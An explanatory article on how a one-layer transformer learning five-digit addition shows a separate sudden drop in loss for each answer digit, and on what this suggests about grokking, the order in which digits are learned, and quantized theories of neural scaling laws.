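# Separate sudden drops in loss for each digit when a transformer learns 5-digit addition

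## What the 5-digit addition experiment did and found

In August 2022 Neel Nanda, a researcher who reverse-engineers small neural networks, reported that the average error of a network learning to add two five-digit numbers fell slightly unevenly. Nanda split that average into six parts, one for each digit of the answer, and found that each part dropped suddenly, mostly at different times. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a paper about addition modulo 113, includes the curves in an appendix.

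The result matters beyond addition because it shows that a loss curve that looks fairly gradual can be made up of sudden drops, in this case one for each digit. Nanda suggested that the smooth training curves of large language models are made up of sudden drops too.

### The task and the network

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a sequence. A token can be a word, part of a word or, as in this experiment, a single character. Nanda wrote each sum as a string of 18 tokens, such as 13452+58321=071773. The answer always has six digits, so a sum below 100,000 begins with a 0. Token 0 of the answer is the leading 0 or 1, and token 5 is the units digit.

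At each position the network assigns a probability to every symbol in its vocabulary. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct symbol. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and 99% gives 0.01. At every training step an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a batch of examples. During training, the network always has the correct earlier digits of the answer in its input when it predicts the next one, so a wrong prediction for one digit doesn't affect the loss on later digits.

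The network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a single layer. It converted each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, each working with 32 numbers, then carried information from earlier positions to the current one. No other component could do this, so digits from the two numbers being added were first combined in the attention heads. A block of 512 simple units then processed the information at each position, and a final step turned the result into probabilities. Nanda and colleagues took these sizes from their main experiment, along with the AdamW optimiser, its learning rate of 0.001 and its weight decay of 1, which steadily shrinks all the weights towards zero.

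Every training batch consisted of newly drawn random pairs of numbers. There are 10<sup>10</sup> possible pairs, counting numbers with leading zeros, so repeats are very rare. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a similar network on 1.8 million sums, and a random draw of that size would contain only about 160 repeats. Under these conditions, memorising answers does not help a network, and the training loss is also the loss on unseen examples.

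### What counts as a phase change

Nanda calls each sudden drop a phase change, meaning a stretch of training in which the loss on some task stays flat or falls slowly, then falls fast, then levels off, tracing a reversed S. He declined to define the term more strictly and described it as an "I know it when I see it" notion. Ideally the curve is flat on both sides of the drop, but in practice he accepts any striking non-convexity, meaning a place where the descent speeds up instead of slowing down.

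This definition of a phase change is loose, with no minimum steepness and no minimum length for the plateau. Nanda acknowledged this in a later post on training dynamics, part of his series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, calling the concept "somewhat fuzzy". He also warned that changes look sharper when plotted as accuracy instead of loss, or on a logarithmic time axis. The addition curves plot loss, so the first effect doesn't apply to them.

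In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) later described a loss curve with much the same shape. They use the term "abrupt learning" for an extended plateau followed by a sudden, sharp improvement, and report it in small transformers on a range of algorithmic tasks, including multi-digit addition. Unlike Nanda's, their definition requires a long plateau.

### The six curves

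The average loss curve in the 2023 appendix has several small bumps as it falls. Nanda and colleagues also plotted the loss for each of the six output tokens, and the bumps line up with drops in the loss of single tokens. During each bump, the network learns to compute one more digit. Token 0's loss begins to fall around step 150. Token 1's follows around step 270, but its drop isn't visible in the average because it overlaps the end of token 0's.

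The separation between digits seems fairly reliable, and it also appears in longer sums. Nanda trained a network on 15-digit addition, where the answer has 16 digits, and saw 16 separate phase changes. Quirke and Barez found a distinct loss curve for each digit in their own one-layer network with three attention heads, and concluded that it learns each digit "semi-independently".

The order in which the digits' losses drop is less settled. Nanda reported that it changes from run to run, though tokens 0 and 1, the leading digits, tend to come first. This is puzzling because the units digit is the only one that never needs a carry. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar leading-digit-first order for sums of four numbers. Neither the 2022 post nor the 2023 paper gives a count of how often the leading digits came first, or any other statistics over random seeds (the starting numbers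 that fix a network's initial weights and the order of its data), for five-digit addition, which was a side experiment. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds and also varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of data. The figures of 150 and 270 steps come from the plotted run, and another seed could well shift them.

### What an average of six curves can hide

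The size of each bump follows from simple arithmetic. Take a network that has learned how often each symbol occurs in each place of the answer and nothing else. Half of all pairs add up to 100,000 or more, so token 0 is a coin toss and costs ln 2 = 0.69. Each of the other five tokens is equally likely to be any digit and costs ln 10 = 2.30. The aggregate loss, meaning the average over the six tokens, is then

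(0.69 + 5 × 2.30) / 6 ≈ 2.03.

An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign would have a loss of ln 12 = 2.48. It could lower that loss to 2.03 without doing any arithmetic.

From 2.03 onwards the digits contribute unequally. Learning token 0 perfectly takes 0.69 / 6 = 0.12 off the aggregate, and learning any other token takes off 2.30 / 6 = 0.38. (For token 1 the true figure is a little smaller. When token 0 is a 1, low values of token 1 are more common than high ones, and when it is a 0 the reverse holds. A network that has noticed this can bring token 1 down to about 2.11 before it can add.)

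The gap between two drops determines whether they show up as two bumps. In an invented example with timings close to the reported ones, the loss on token 0 falls in a straight line to zero between steps 150 and 300, the loss on token 1 does the same between steps 250 and 350, and the losses on the other four tokens stay at 2.30. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the loss on token 1 didn't start falling until step 500.

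| Step | Token 0 | Token 1 | Aggregate loss | Aggregate loss if token 1 waits until step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 200 | 0.46 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 250 | 0.23 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| 350 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.92 |

When the second drop starts early, the aggregate loss falls from 2.03 to 1.54 without a pause. The slope steepens at step 250, but in a real curve, rounded corners or batch-to-batch noise could hide a bend like that. When the second drop starts late, the aggregate loss stays at 1.92 for 200 steps beforehand, and this plateau is easy to see.

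The example also raises a small problem with the 2023 paper's description of its plot. In the example, token 1 accounts for 0.38 of the total fall of 0.50. If token 1's loss in the real experiment fell most of the way to zero around step 270, then token 1 caused most of the first big drop in the average loss. The paper attributes that drop to token 0 and calls token 1's phase change hidden.

The average of convex curves is convex, so if the loss for each of the six digits had fallen quickly at first and then ever more slowly, the aggregate loss curve would have no bumps apart from noise. A genuine bump therefore shows that the loss for at least one digit began to fall faster partway through training. A smooth aggregate curve doesn't show that every digit improved smoothly, because abrupt drops can overlap and average out to a smooth curve.

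When the loss is averaged over more parts, each bump is also smaller. In 15-digit addition, each full digit contributes 2.30 / 16 = 0.14 to the aggregate loss, and the leading token only 0.04. The timing of the drops can matter as much as their number. In another of Nanda's small tasks, the network reads a string of numbers, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and has to repeat that number. It learns ten separate rules, one for each possible answer, and the loss for each rule has its own phase change. All ten phase changes happen at about the same time, and the overall curve looks less bumpy than the one for addition.

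### Why this is not grokking

The paper that contains the addition curves is about grokking, which is easily confused with the sudden drops in loss that those curves show. In grokking, a network first memorises a limited training set and only much later, and abruptly, begins to get unseen examples right. In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, a network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon answered all of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining sums did not approach 100% until after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

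Grokking is a gap between training loss and test loss that opens and later closes. When the transformer trains on fresh data, every example is new to it, so no such gap appears. The loss for each digit still drops suddenly and separately under these conditions.

Five-digit addition can also produce grokking when data is scarce. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on just 700 sums, about seven in every hundred million of those possible. Training loss and test loss diverged, and test loss fell sharply later. Nanda found the number 700 by trial, halving the search range by hand until he was just above the point at which the network stops merely memorising. The network only memorises if it has far fewer sums, and it learns to add straight away if it has plenty.

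Google's PAIR research group calls grokking "a contingent phenomenon" because it disappears if the network size, weight decay or amount of data is not right. The modular addition results support this. Networks trained on 60% or more of the possible sums generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 passes. A network without weight decay never grokked.

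Phase changes require fewer conditions than grokking. Gopalani and Hu used no weight decay and drew a new batch of 256 examples at every step, and their networks still plateaued before improving suddenly. This shows that the pattern can occur without repeated data or a penalty on large weights. However, their main task was a running sum over neighbouring numbers, so the result does not settle what would happen in five-digit addition without weight decay. Nanda treats the phase change as the more basic phenomenon. In this account, some solutions are hard for training to reach, so the network makes little progress towards them before improving suddenly. When data is limited and weight decay favours the general solution, the phase change appears as grokking, because memorising is easier to reach and the network does it first.

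Nanda did not establish what the network computes when the loss on a digit falls. Of the small tasks in which he saw phase changes, he fully reverse-engineered only modular addition, where the network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. His preliminary look at five-digit addition suggested a variant of the same method, but he did not write up that analysis. Quirke and Barez set out to find the circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a computation. They point out that the earlier work showed a distinct loss curve for each digit but did not identify the circuit behind any of them.

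## Why each digit is learned suddenly, and in what order

### Parts that are useless on their own

Nanda conjectures that the loss drops suddenly because it depends on circuits whose parts are useful only together. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change there would lower the loss. If two parts of a circuit each lower the loss only when the other already works, neither changes much at first. As one improves, the other has more effect on the loss and improves faster, which in turn speeds up the first and produces a phase change.

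Addition relies on parts of the model that are of little use without each other. To get the hundreds digit right, an attention head has to bring together the two hundreds digits, and later units have to add them. Fetching only one of the digits doesn't help, because if one number has a 7 in the hundreds column and the other could have anything, every value of the answer's hundreds digit is still equally likely. Fetching both is of little use until the later units can add them.

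Nanda worked out the idea on a different task, in which a network must predict a repeated stretch in a sequence of random tokens. The known solution uses two attention heads. One marks each position with the token before it, and the other uses those marks to find what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Because the tokens are random, the first head cannot lower the loss without the second. Nanda's best guess is that training can start because a new network already contains faint, accidental versions of the useful parts. For example, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens picks up a little information about the previous one. He called this account speculative, and he had not checked that his network used the two-head solution.

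Two weights are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose a model multiplies weights a and b, and the product should be 1. The loss is ½(1 − ab)², and gradient descent in very small steps gives

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

The speed of each weight is proportional to the size of the other, and if both are exactly zero, neither ever moves. If they start out equal, the product u = ab follows

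du/dt = 2u(1 − u).

This is the logistic growth equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from u = 0.0001, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.41 in the first period and from 0.41 to 0.005 in the second. A model with a single weight w and loss ½(1 − w)² has no such delay. Starting from zero, w grows fastest at the beginning, passing 0.1 after 0.1 units of time and reaching 0.9 after 2.3.

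Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual scaling of layers the "dynamical feedback principle". They also describe how several such products, learned side by side at different speeds, start to grow rapidly one after another. If a second product grows half as fast as the first from the same starting point, it has reached only 0.03 when the first reaches 0.9. The combined loss then has two separate drops, much like the loss curves for the digits.

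The equation illustrates Nanda's conjecture but does not prove it for addition. Gopalani and Hu's experiments on transformers learning the running-sum task bear on it more directly. When they fixed the attention weights and embeddings from a trained network and retrained everything else from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Similarly, in the two-weight model, a rises without delay when b is fixed at 1. Fixing either weight has this effect in the two-weight model, but a transformer that started with trained processing units and had to learn its attention pattern still went through a long plateau. The attention pattern was the bottleneck, so the dependence was more one-sided than the conjecture suggests. The pattern also improved gradually during the plateau, before the loss changed much. The plateau appeared under plain stochastic gradient descent too, so it is not specific to the Adam family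 of optimisers.

An earlier study of addition also points to attention. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained one-layer networks on three-digit sums and saw the attention pattern change abruptly as the loss dropped. After the change, the heads paired digits in the same column. Different heads could change at different times. Kruthoff trained on a limited set of sums, and the networks never became fully accurate.

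### How many columns each digit needs

The digits of an answer depend on different numbers of columns. For the hundreds digit (token 3), a network that adds the two hundreds digits correctly but has no information about carries can narrow the answer to two candidates, such as 4 and 5. About half of all sums carry a 1 into that column, so the two candidates are about equally likely and the loss falls from 2.30 to about 0.69 (ln 2).

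The two tens digits usually determine whether there is a carry. If they add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to exactly 9, there is a carry only when the units produce one. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the remaining loss is a tenth of 0.69, or about 0.07.

Token 0 is easier. It is 1 if the two leading digits add up to 10 or more and 0 if they add up to 8 or less, so those two digits alone are enough to bring its loss down to 0.07. The units digit, token 5, depends only on its own column.

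The table shows the lowest loss a network could reach on each token from the digits listed, without using the earlier digits of the answer. These losses are calculated rather than taken from a training run. "The column" means the token's own column, except for token 0, where it means the top column.

| Digits used | Token 0 | Tokens 1 to 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
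| One digit of the column | 0.50 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Both digits of the column | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The column and the next one to the right | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

For a middle digit, adding the two digits in the column lowers the loss by 1.61 nats, and finding the carry lowers it by another 0.62. A network could learn these two steps at different times, and the loss on that single digit would then fall in stages.

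### The circuits behind the curves

Quirke and Barez, who gave the first full account of the circuits, did find a lag of this kind. They divided addition into sub-tasks. "Base Add" adds a column's two digits and ignores carries. "Make Carry 1" and "Make Sum 9" detect whether a column produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9. "Use Carry 1" applies a carry from the column to the right, and "Use Sum 9" passes a carry on through a column that adds up to 9. For the thousands digit, token 2, they plotted the loss separately for sums that need a carry and sums that don't. Both losses started equally high and dropped quickly, but the loss for sums without a carry dropped faster. They concluded that the network refines the two sub-tasks separately.

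Quirke and Barez's trained network did no useful work until it reached the equals sign, and then worked out one digit of the answer at each step. For a middle digit, one of the three attention heads fetched the digit's own column, another tested whether the next column to the right added up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9, and the third tested the column beyond that for a carry. To check these roles, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. Replacing the output of the head for the digit's own column raised the loss on carry-free sums from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing that of either other head raised it only to 0.08. They believe the later units store the right answer for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations the heads can deliver, but they did not confirm this by experiment.

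A circuit that covers three columns should fail when a carry has to travel further. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry from the units passes through two columns that each add up to 9 before it reaches the thousands. Quirke and Barez predicted high loss on such sums and found it, even though they had added extra such sums to the training data. In randomly drawn sums, two given columns both add up to 9 only 1% of the time, so a network can fail on these cases and still have an average loss close to zero.

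### Why the units digit does not come first

Token 5 is the only digit in the table that can be computed from a single column, which makes it more surprising that the model tended to learn the leading digits first in Nanda's runs.

Quirke and Barez saw part of the same pattern. The loss on token 1 started lower than the loss on tokens 2 to 4 and stayed lower, with different seeds and in 10-digit and 15-digit addition. They suggest that the network has spare capacity at the equals sign and uses it for the first digits, but they had not worked out the details. Even without spare capacity, token 0 already narrows down token 1 a little, which explains part of token 1's lower starting loss.

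*Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026) is the most detailed study of the order in which digits are learned. The team trained six-layer transformers with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999, and tracked how often each digit of the answer was wrong. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. With answers written in the normal way, the network learned the tens digit after about 25,000 steps and the units digit after about 40,000.

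The network learned the digits from the top down even when it was trained to write the units digit first, as people do on paper, though this training took longer. The order stayed the same when the team scrambled the output digits, reversed the digits of the input numbers, used only two numbers, or trained larger networks with up to 100 million parameters. A language model with a billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, followed the same order when the team fine-tuned it on these sums.

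Their explanation is that training picks up the simplest correlations in the data first. They measured these as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In these sums, a single input digit has nonzero mutual information with an answer digit only when both are leading digits. Once the carry out of a column is known, however, a single input digit from that column does give information about the answer digit in that column.

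The same reasoning works for two five-digit numbers, and it explains the second row of the table. If one number begins with a 9, the total reaches 100,000 about 95% of the time. One leading digit therefore lowers the loss on token 0 from 0.69 to 0.50 before the network combines any digits, so training can make progress from the first step. A single digit helps with token 1 only once token 0 is available. If a number begins with a 7 and token 0 is a 0, then token 1 has to be 7, 8 or 9. On average, adding one digit of the column to token 0 lowers the loss on token 1 from 2.11 to 1.87. For token 2, the network would need the carry out of the thousands column, which it can get by comparing token 1 with the sum of the top column. The units digit comes last. Its rule is the simplest, but no single digit gives a partial answer, and the carry that would make one informative is the last to become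 available.

The team also tested whether learning the lower digits depends on learning the higher ones. With reversed answers, they replaced the thousands digit in the training data with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network wrote this digit last, so it did not see the random digit when predicting the others. After hundreds of thousands of steps, it still got most of the lower digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than random guessing. When they kept the answers correct but left the thousands digit out of the loss, the network again failed to learn the other three digits in 800,000 steps. The dependence was weaker among the lower digits. With a random tens digit, the network still learned the units. With answers in the normal order and a random hundreds digit, it learned both the tens and the units but took about five times as long.

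These results conflict less than they seem to with the "semi-independent" digits of Quirke and Barez and with the findings of Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024). In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on four-digit and five-digit sums with reversed answers. Their networks also learned the higher digits first, but progress on one digit had almost no correlation with progress on another. This doesn't rule out dependence, because a digit that has to wait for another improves at a different time. Likewise, separate circuits in a finished network don't show that training could have built them in any order. The experiments with the missing thousands digit test dependence more directly, although they used sums of four numbers and a much larger network than Nanda's.

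Xu and colleagues explain the order differently, concluding that the network learns the hardest positions first. In their training data, at least one of the two numbers always had a non-zero leading digit, so the network never saw a top column of two zeros and had to generalise to it. This can't be the general explanation, because the sums in *Shattered Compositionality* included such columns and the digits were learned in the same order.

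The model in Gopalani and Hu's plateau study also learned the leading digit first. It was a small transformer trained to add numbers of up to four digits, again with reversed answers. Although the leading digit came last in the output, the model already predicted this 0 or 1 correctly during the plateau, before it had learned the other digits.

### Multiplication is learned from both ends

If the order depends on which partial clues are available, it should change with the operation. In multiplication, the units digit does have such a clue. If either number ends in 0, so does the product, and if either number is even, so is the product. *Shattered Compositionality* trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The networks learned the units digit early, while also learning digits from the leading one down.

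Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (October 2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found a similar order for products of two four-digit numbers. Their six-layer network started with the first and last of the answer's eight digits, then learned the second and seventh, then the third and sixth, and finally the middle two. They explain this order by how much goes into computing each digit. The last digit needs a single product of two input digits, whereas the middle columns add up three or four such products and receive large carries. The best network got 89% of answers entirely right when the digits had spaces between them. Without the spaces, it got 1%, and the middle digits never converged.

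Both explanations predict that a model learns the outer digits of a product before the middle ones. Their predictions differ for addition, where the units digit depends on the fewest input digits but is learned late. The number of input digits each answer digit depends on therefore can't fully explain the order in which they are learned.

### How stable the order is

Satariyan and colleagues found the same order for multiplication in all three seeds they tried. *Shattered Compositionality* reports two further seeds for sums of four numbers with reversed answers, and both gave the same order, from the highest digit down, with small differences in timing. Some changes to the network affected the end of the sequence. With two other methods of encoding each token's position, the network had not learned the units digit after two million steps. In a variant where earlier positions can also use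 information from later ones, errors on the units digit eventually fell below those on the tens.

Nanda's order was less stable, but the early lead of tokens 0 and 1 agrees with the later studies of addition. The order may have varied because the drops were close together. In the plotted run, the losses for tokens 0 and 1 began to fall about 120 steps apart, whereas those for the tens and units in the four-number sums were about 15,000 steps apart. In the two-weight model, a starting value ten times smaller delays the drop by 1.15 units of time, about half as long as the drop takes. Chance differences in the initial weights could decide which digit comes first if two digits improve at nearly the same rate, but a large difference in rates would outweigh them. Nanda's network also had one layer and trained on fresh data, while the six-layer network had gone through its million sums about twenty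 times by the time it learned the units digit.

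## The view that smooth loss curves are sums of many sudden steps

### Nanda's conjecture

In 2022 Nanda conjectured that every circuit in a network forms in a phase change, so phase changes happen all the time while a large model trains. A small network with one task needs only a few circuits, and each leaves a visible bump in the loss curve. A large language model needs many circuits that differ in difficulty and importance, so they form at different times and the combined curve looks smooth. Nanda suggested that scaling laws, the formulas that describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, might reflect the statistics of these circuits. He was confident in his experiments but called the extension to large models speculative.

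The conjecture holds only if the phase changes happen at different times. In Nanda's number-repeating task, the ten rules, which he calls skip trigrams, are equally hard to learn, so their drops in loss happen at nearly the same time. Nanda thought the drops for the digits of a sum happen at different times because some digits are much harder to learn than others.

His best evidence from language models was the induction head, an attention head that finds what followed the current token earlier in the text. Researchers at Anthropic had found that in models with up to 13 billion parameters, these heads form within a narrow stretch of training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text. This is a real phase change, but it is easy to see because many similar heads form at about the same time. It provides little evidence about the many other circuits that would have to form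 unnoticed.

### From frequencies to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of idea into a quantitative theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, naming Nanda's conjecture as a strong influence. They wanted to explain why average loss follows a power law (it is proportional to a fixed negative power of model size or training time) while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly.

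The quantization model rests on three hypotheses. The first is that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. The second is that some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The third is that the frequencies with which the quanta are used follow a power law.

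Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least. The probability that a randomly chosen token depends on quantum k is

p<sub>k</sub> = k<sup>−(α+1)</sup> / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that its loss is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the average loss is

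L<sub>n</sub> = a + (b − a)(p<sub>n+1</sub> + p<sub>n+2</sub> + …).

The excess loss, L<sub>n</sub> − a, is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of everything the network has not yet learned. For large n, the sum is close to an integral, and the integral of k<sup>−(α+1)</sup> from n to infinity is n<sup>−α</sup>/α. This gives

L<sub>n</sub> − a ≈ (b − a) n<sup>−α</sup> / (α ζ(α+1)),

which is a power law in n.

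The individual steps soon become too small to see. Learning quantum k removes about α/k of the excess loss that remains at that point. If α is 0.4, the tenth quantum removes about 4% and the thousandth about 0.04%.

Two further assumptions relate n to network size and training time. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and the excess loss falls as N<sup>−α</sup>. Michaud and colleagues also assume that learning quantum k takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p<sub>k</sub>, because rare quanta contribute less to each gradient. If the first quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes Tn<sup>α+1</sup> steps. After S steps, the network has learned (S/T)<sup>1/(α+1)</sup> quanta, and the excess loss falls as S<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>.

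Researchers still use the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats model size and the amount of unique text as two limits on the number of quanta a network can learn, and derives a formula for the loss from both limits. A good fit to such a formula would not show that the quanta exist, since a theory in which learning is gradual could predict a similar curve.

### A test with 500 known skills

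Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task whose quanta they knew. It had 500 subtasks, each with its own three bits out of 100 random bits in the input. The network had to compute the parity of those three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. Another part of the input identified the subtask, but the network had to learn which three bits mattered. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4, so a batch of 20,000 examples contained about 6,900 of the most common subtask and about one of the rarest.

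The loss on each subtask went through its own phase change. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks with more training data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The timing did not fit the theory as well. Learning time was proportional to p<sup>−0.81</sup>, not p<sup>−1</sup>, so the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. The average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 in training steps, while the theory predicted 0.29. Replacing p<sup>−1</sup> with p<sup>−0.81</sup> would raise the prediction only to 0.35. Part of the remaining gap may come from having only 500 subtasks, which makes the loss approach zero faster than a power law would.

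Parity is also an unusually favourable case for sudden learning, because a network that has found two of the three bits can still do no better than guess. The experiment shows that many sharp drops can add up to a smooth power law, but it doesn't show whether language is made of skills like these.

### Sharp and gradual improvement in language models

Michaud and colleagues studied language using EleutherAI's Pythia family of models. They recorded the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), on about 10 million individual tokens. Across the six smallest, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083.

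On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics to describe this, calling a token "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on many that each help a little.

The idea of polygenic tokens makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. The sharp examples are not decisive either, because there was only one training run for each model size, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that some drops could be noise. With just seven sizes, a steady improvement between two neighbouring models can also look like a jump. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

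Their other measurements on Pythia provide little evidence either way. An exponent of 0.083 for model size implies one of 0.077 for training steps, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06. The loss fell more slowly than predicted, whereas in the parity task it fell faster. Small models may run out of capacity late in training, which would flatten their curves. Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta by grouping tokens that produced similar gradients in the smallest model. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with an expected −1.08. On the parity task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

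Scaling laws also have explanations that do not involve discrete skills. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* starts from the fact that language models represent many more features than they have dimensions. These features interfere with one another, and the loss from this interference shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's width. This mechanism does not require a model to learn any feature suddenly.

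### Addition does not follow the predicted order

In five-digit addition, the losses on the six answer digits allow a simple check on the order in which a network should learn its quanta. This check is an inference from those losses, not a published test of the theory.

Every answer contains all six digits, so all six are used equally often, but learning token 0 can remove only 0.69 nats of loss, compared with about 2.30 for each of the others. Token 0 tends to be learned first, although it would be learned last if usefulness set the order. Usefulness also fails to predict the order when the digits are divided into smaller skills. Adding the units column removes 2.30 nats, more than any other single skill in the task, yet the units digit is not usually learned first.

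Since frequency is equal across digits and usefulness predicts the wrong order, the order must come from how difficult each digit is to learn or which other digits it depends on. This is evidence against the rule for ordering the quanta, but not against the idea that loss falls in steps. Michaud and colleagues were considering a huge number of skills with very different frequencies, and frequency could outweigh everything else there. They also suggested that a hierarchy of dependent quanta might be more realistic than the independent quanta they assumed.

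### Competition and dependence between skills

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Michaud, later revised the account of timing. They trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were proportional to 1/p, the rare task would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to improve quickly at it just as it finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

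They trace it to competition between the skills' gradients in the optimiser. Adam and its variants, including the AdamW that Nanda used, rescale the gradient before changing the weights. In the extreme case, the optimiser uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Until the network learns the common skill, that skill's large gradient determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned it, that gradient vanishes and the next skill's gradient determines the signs, however small it is. Plain gradient descent adds the two gradients, and in their simulations learning the rare skill this way did take a time roughly proportional to 1/p.

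The idealised Domino model assumes that the network learns strictly one skill at a time and that each skill takes equally long. Learning n skills then takes time proportional to n instead of n<sup>α+1</sup>, and the excess loss falls as S<sup>−α</sup>. For the parity task with α = 0.4, this gives an exponent of 0.40, which is closer to the measured 0.45 than the original prediction of 0.29. In the team's own parity experiments, the exponents for the best-performing Adam settings tended to lie between the two predictions.

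The Domino model also suggests why addition has visible bumps. If each skill's loss falls at a steady rate while the network learns it, and the network learns the most useful skills first, the total loss falls more and more slowly, and the curve has no bumps even though the steps do not overlap. In the addition task, the network learns token 0 early, which removes little loss, so the curve steepens when the network moves on to a digit that removes more.

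But the strict Domino model still orders skills by frequency, so it cannot explain why token 0 comes first. In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, a network had to compute three equally frequent parities: one of two bits, one of two other bits, and one of all four together. It began to learn the four-bit parity only after learning both two-bit parities. When the team replaced the four-bit parity with one of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it, so it had evidently been building on the two-bit parities. *Shattered Compositionality* reports a similar case in addition, where the lower digits depend on the thousands digit.

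In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) model the time needed to learn a quantum as proportional to κ/p, where p is again the frequency of use and κ is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network already knows. All six digits of a sum have the same p, so κ alone would decide the order in which they are learned. But κ can explain that order only if it is measured independently, because otherwise a digit is called difficult just because it was learned late.

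Minniti and colleagues designed parity tasks whose difficulty they could control. When a network trained on 64 equally complex tasks, it learned the more frequent ones earlier. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop for a single task. In another experiment, each task combined a unique part with a part shared with other tasks. The loss on one task fell to about half a bit when the network learned one part, stayed there, and fell again when it learned the other.

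They also showed that a task's frequency can matter more than its dependence on simpler tasks. The network learned simple tasks first when it saw them about as often as the compound tasks built from them, but it learned most of the compound tasks before their components when the compound tasks were five times as common. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on natural language.

There is evidence that language models learn skills in a stable order, but not that they learn each skill suddenly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They ranked the tasks by when each model first reached a fixed accuracy, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 between models. Copying came first and multistep arithmetic late, and compound tasks usually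 came after their components. These results favour a theory in which skills depend on one another over one in which they are independent. They cannot show whether each skill arrived abruptly, because the models were saved only about every 20 billion tokens.

### A direct search for hidden steps

If most tokens depend on several skills, plotting the loss on each token separately will not reveal the steps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore also split up the loss on each token. Their method, POLCA, uses the fact that every change in loss comes from a change in the network's weights, which is a sum of changes in separate directions.

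Between two nearby points in training, the change in a token's loss is approximately g · Δθ, where g is the gradient of the loss and Δθ is the change in the weights. For a set of perpendicular directions b, each of length 1, the share that belongs to one direction is

(b · g)(b · Δθ),

plus a small correction for curvature. Adding up these shares over training gives a separate curve for every token and every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the average loss was most sharply curved, and dropped those along which it rose over the whole of training. For each remaining direction, they used a clustering algorithm to group tokens with similar curves.

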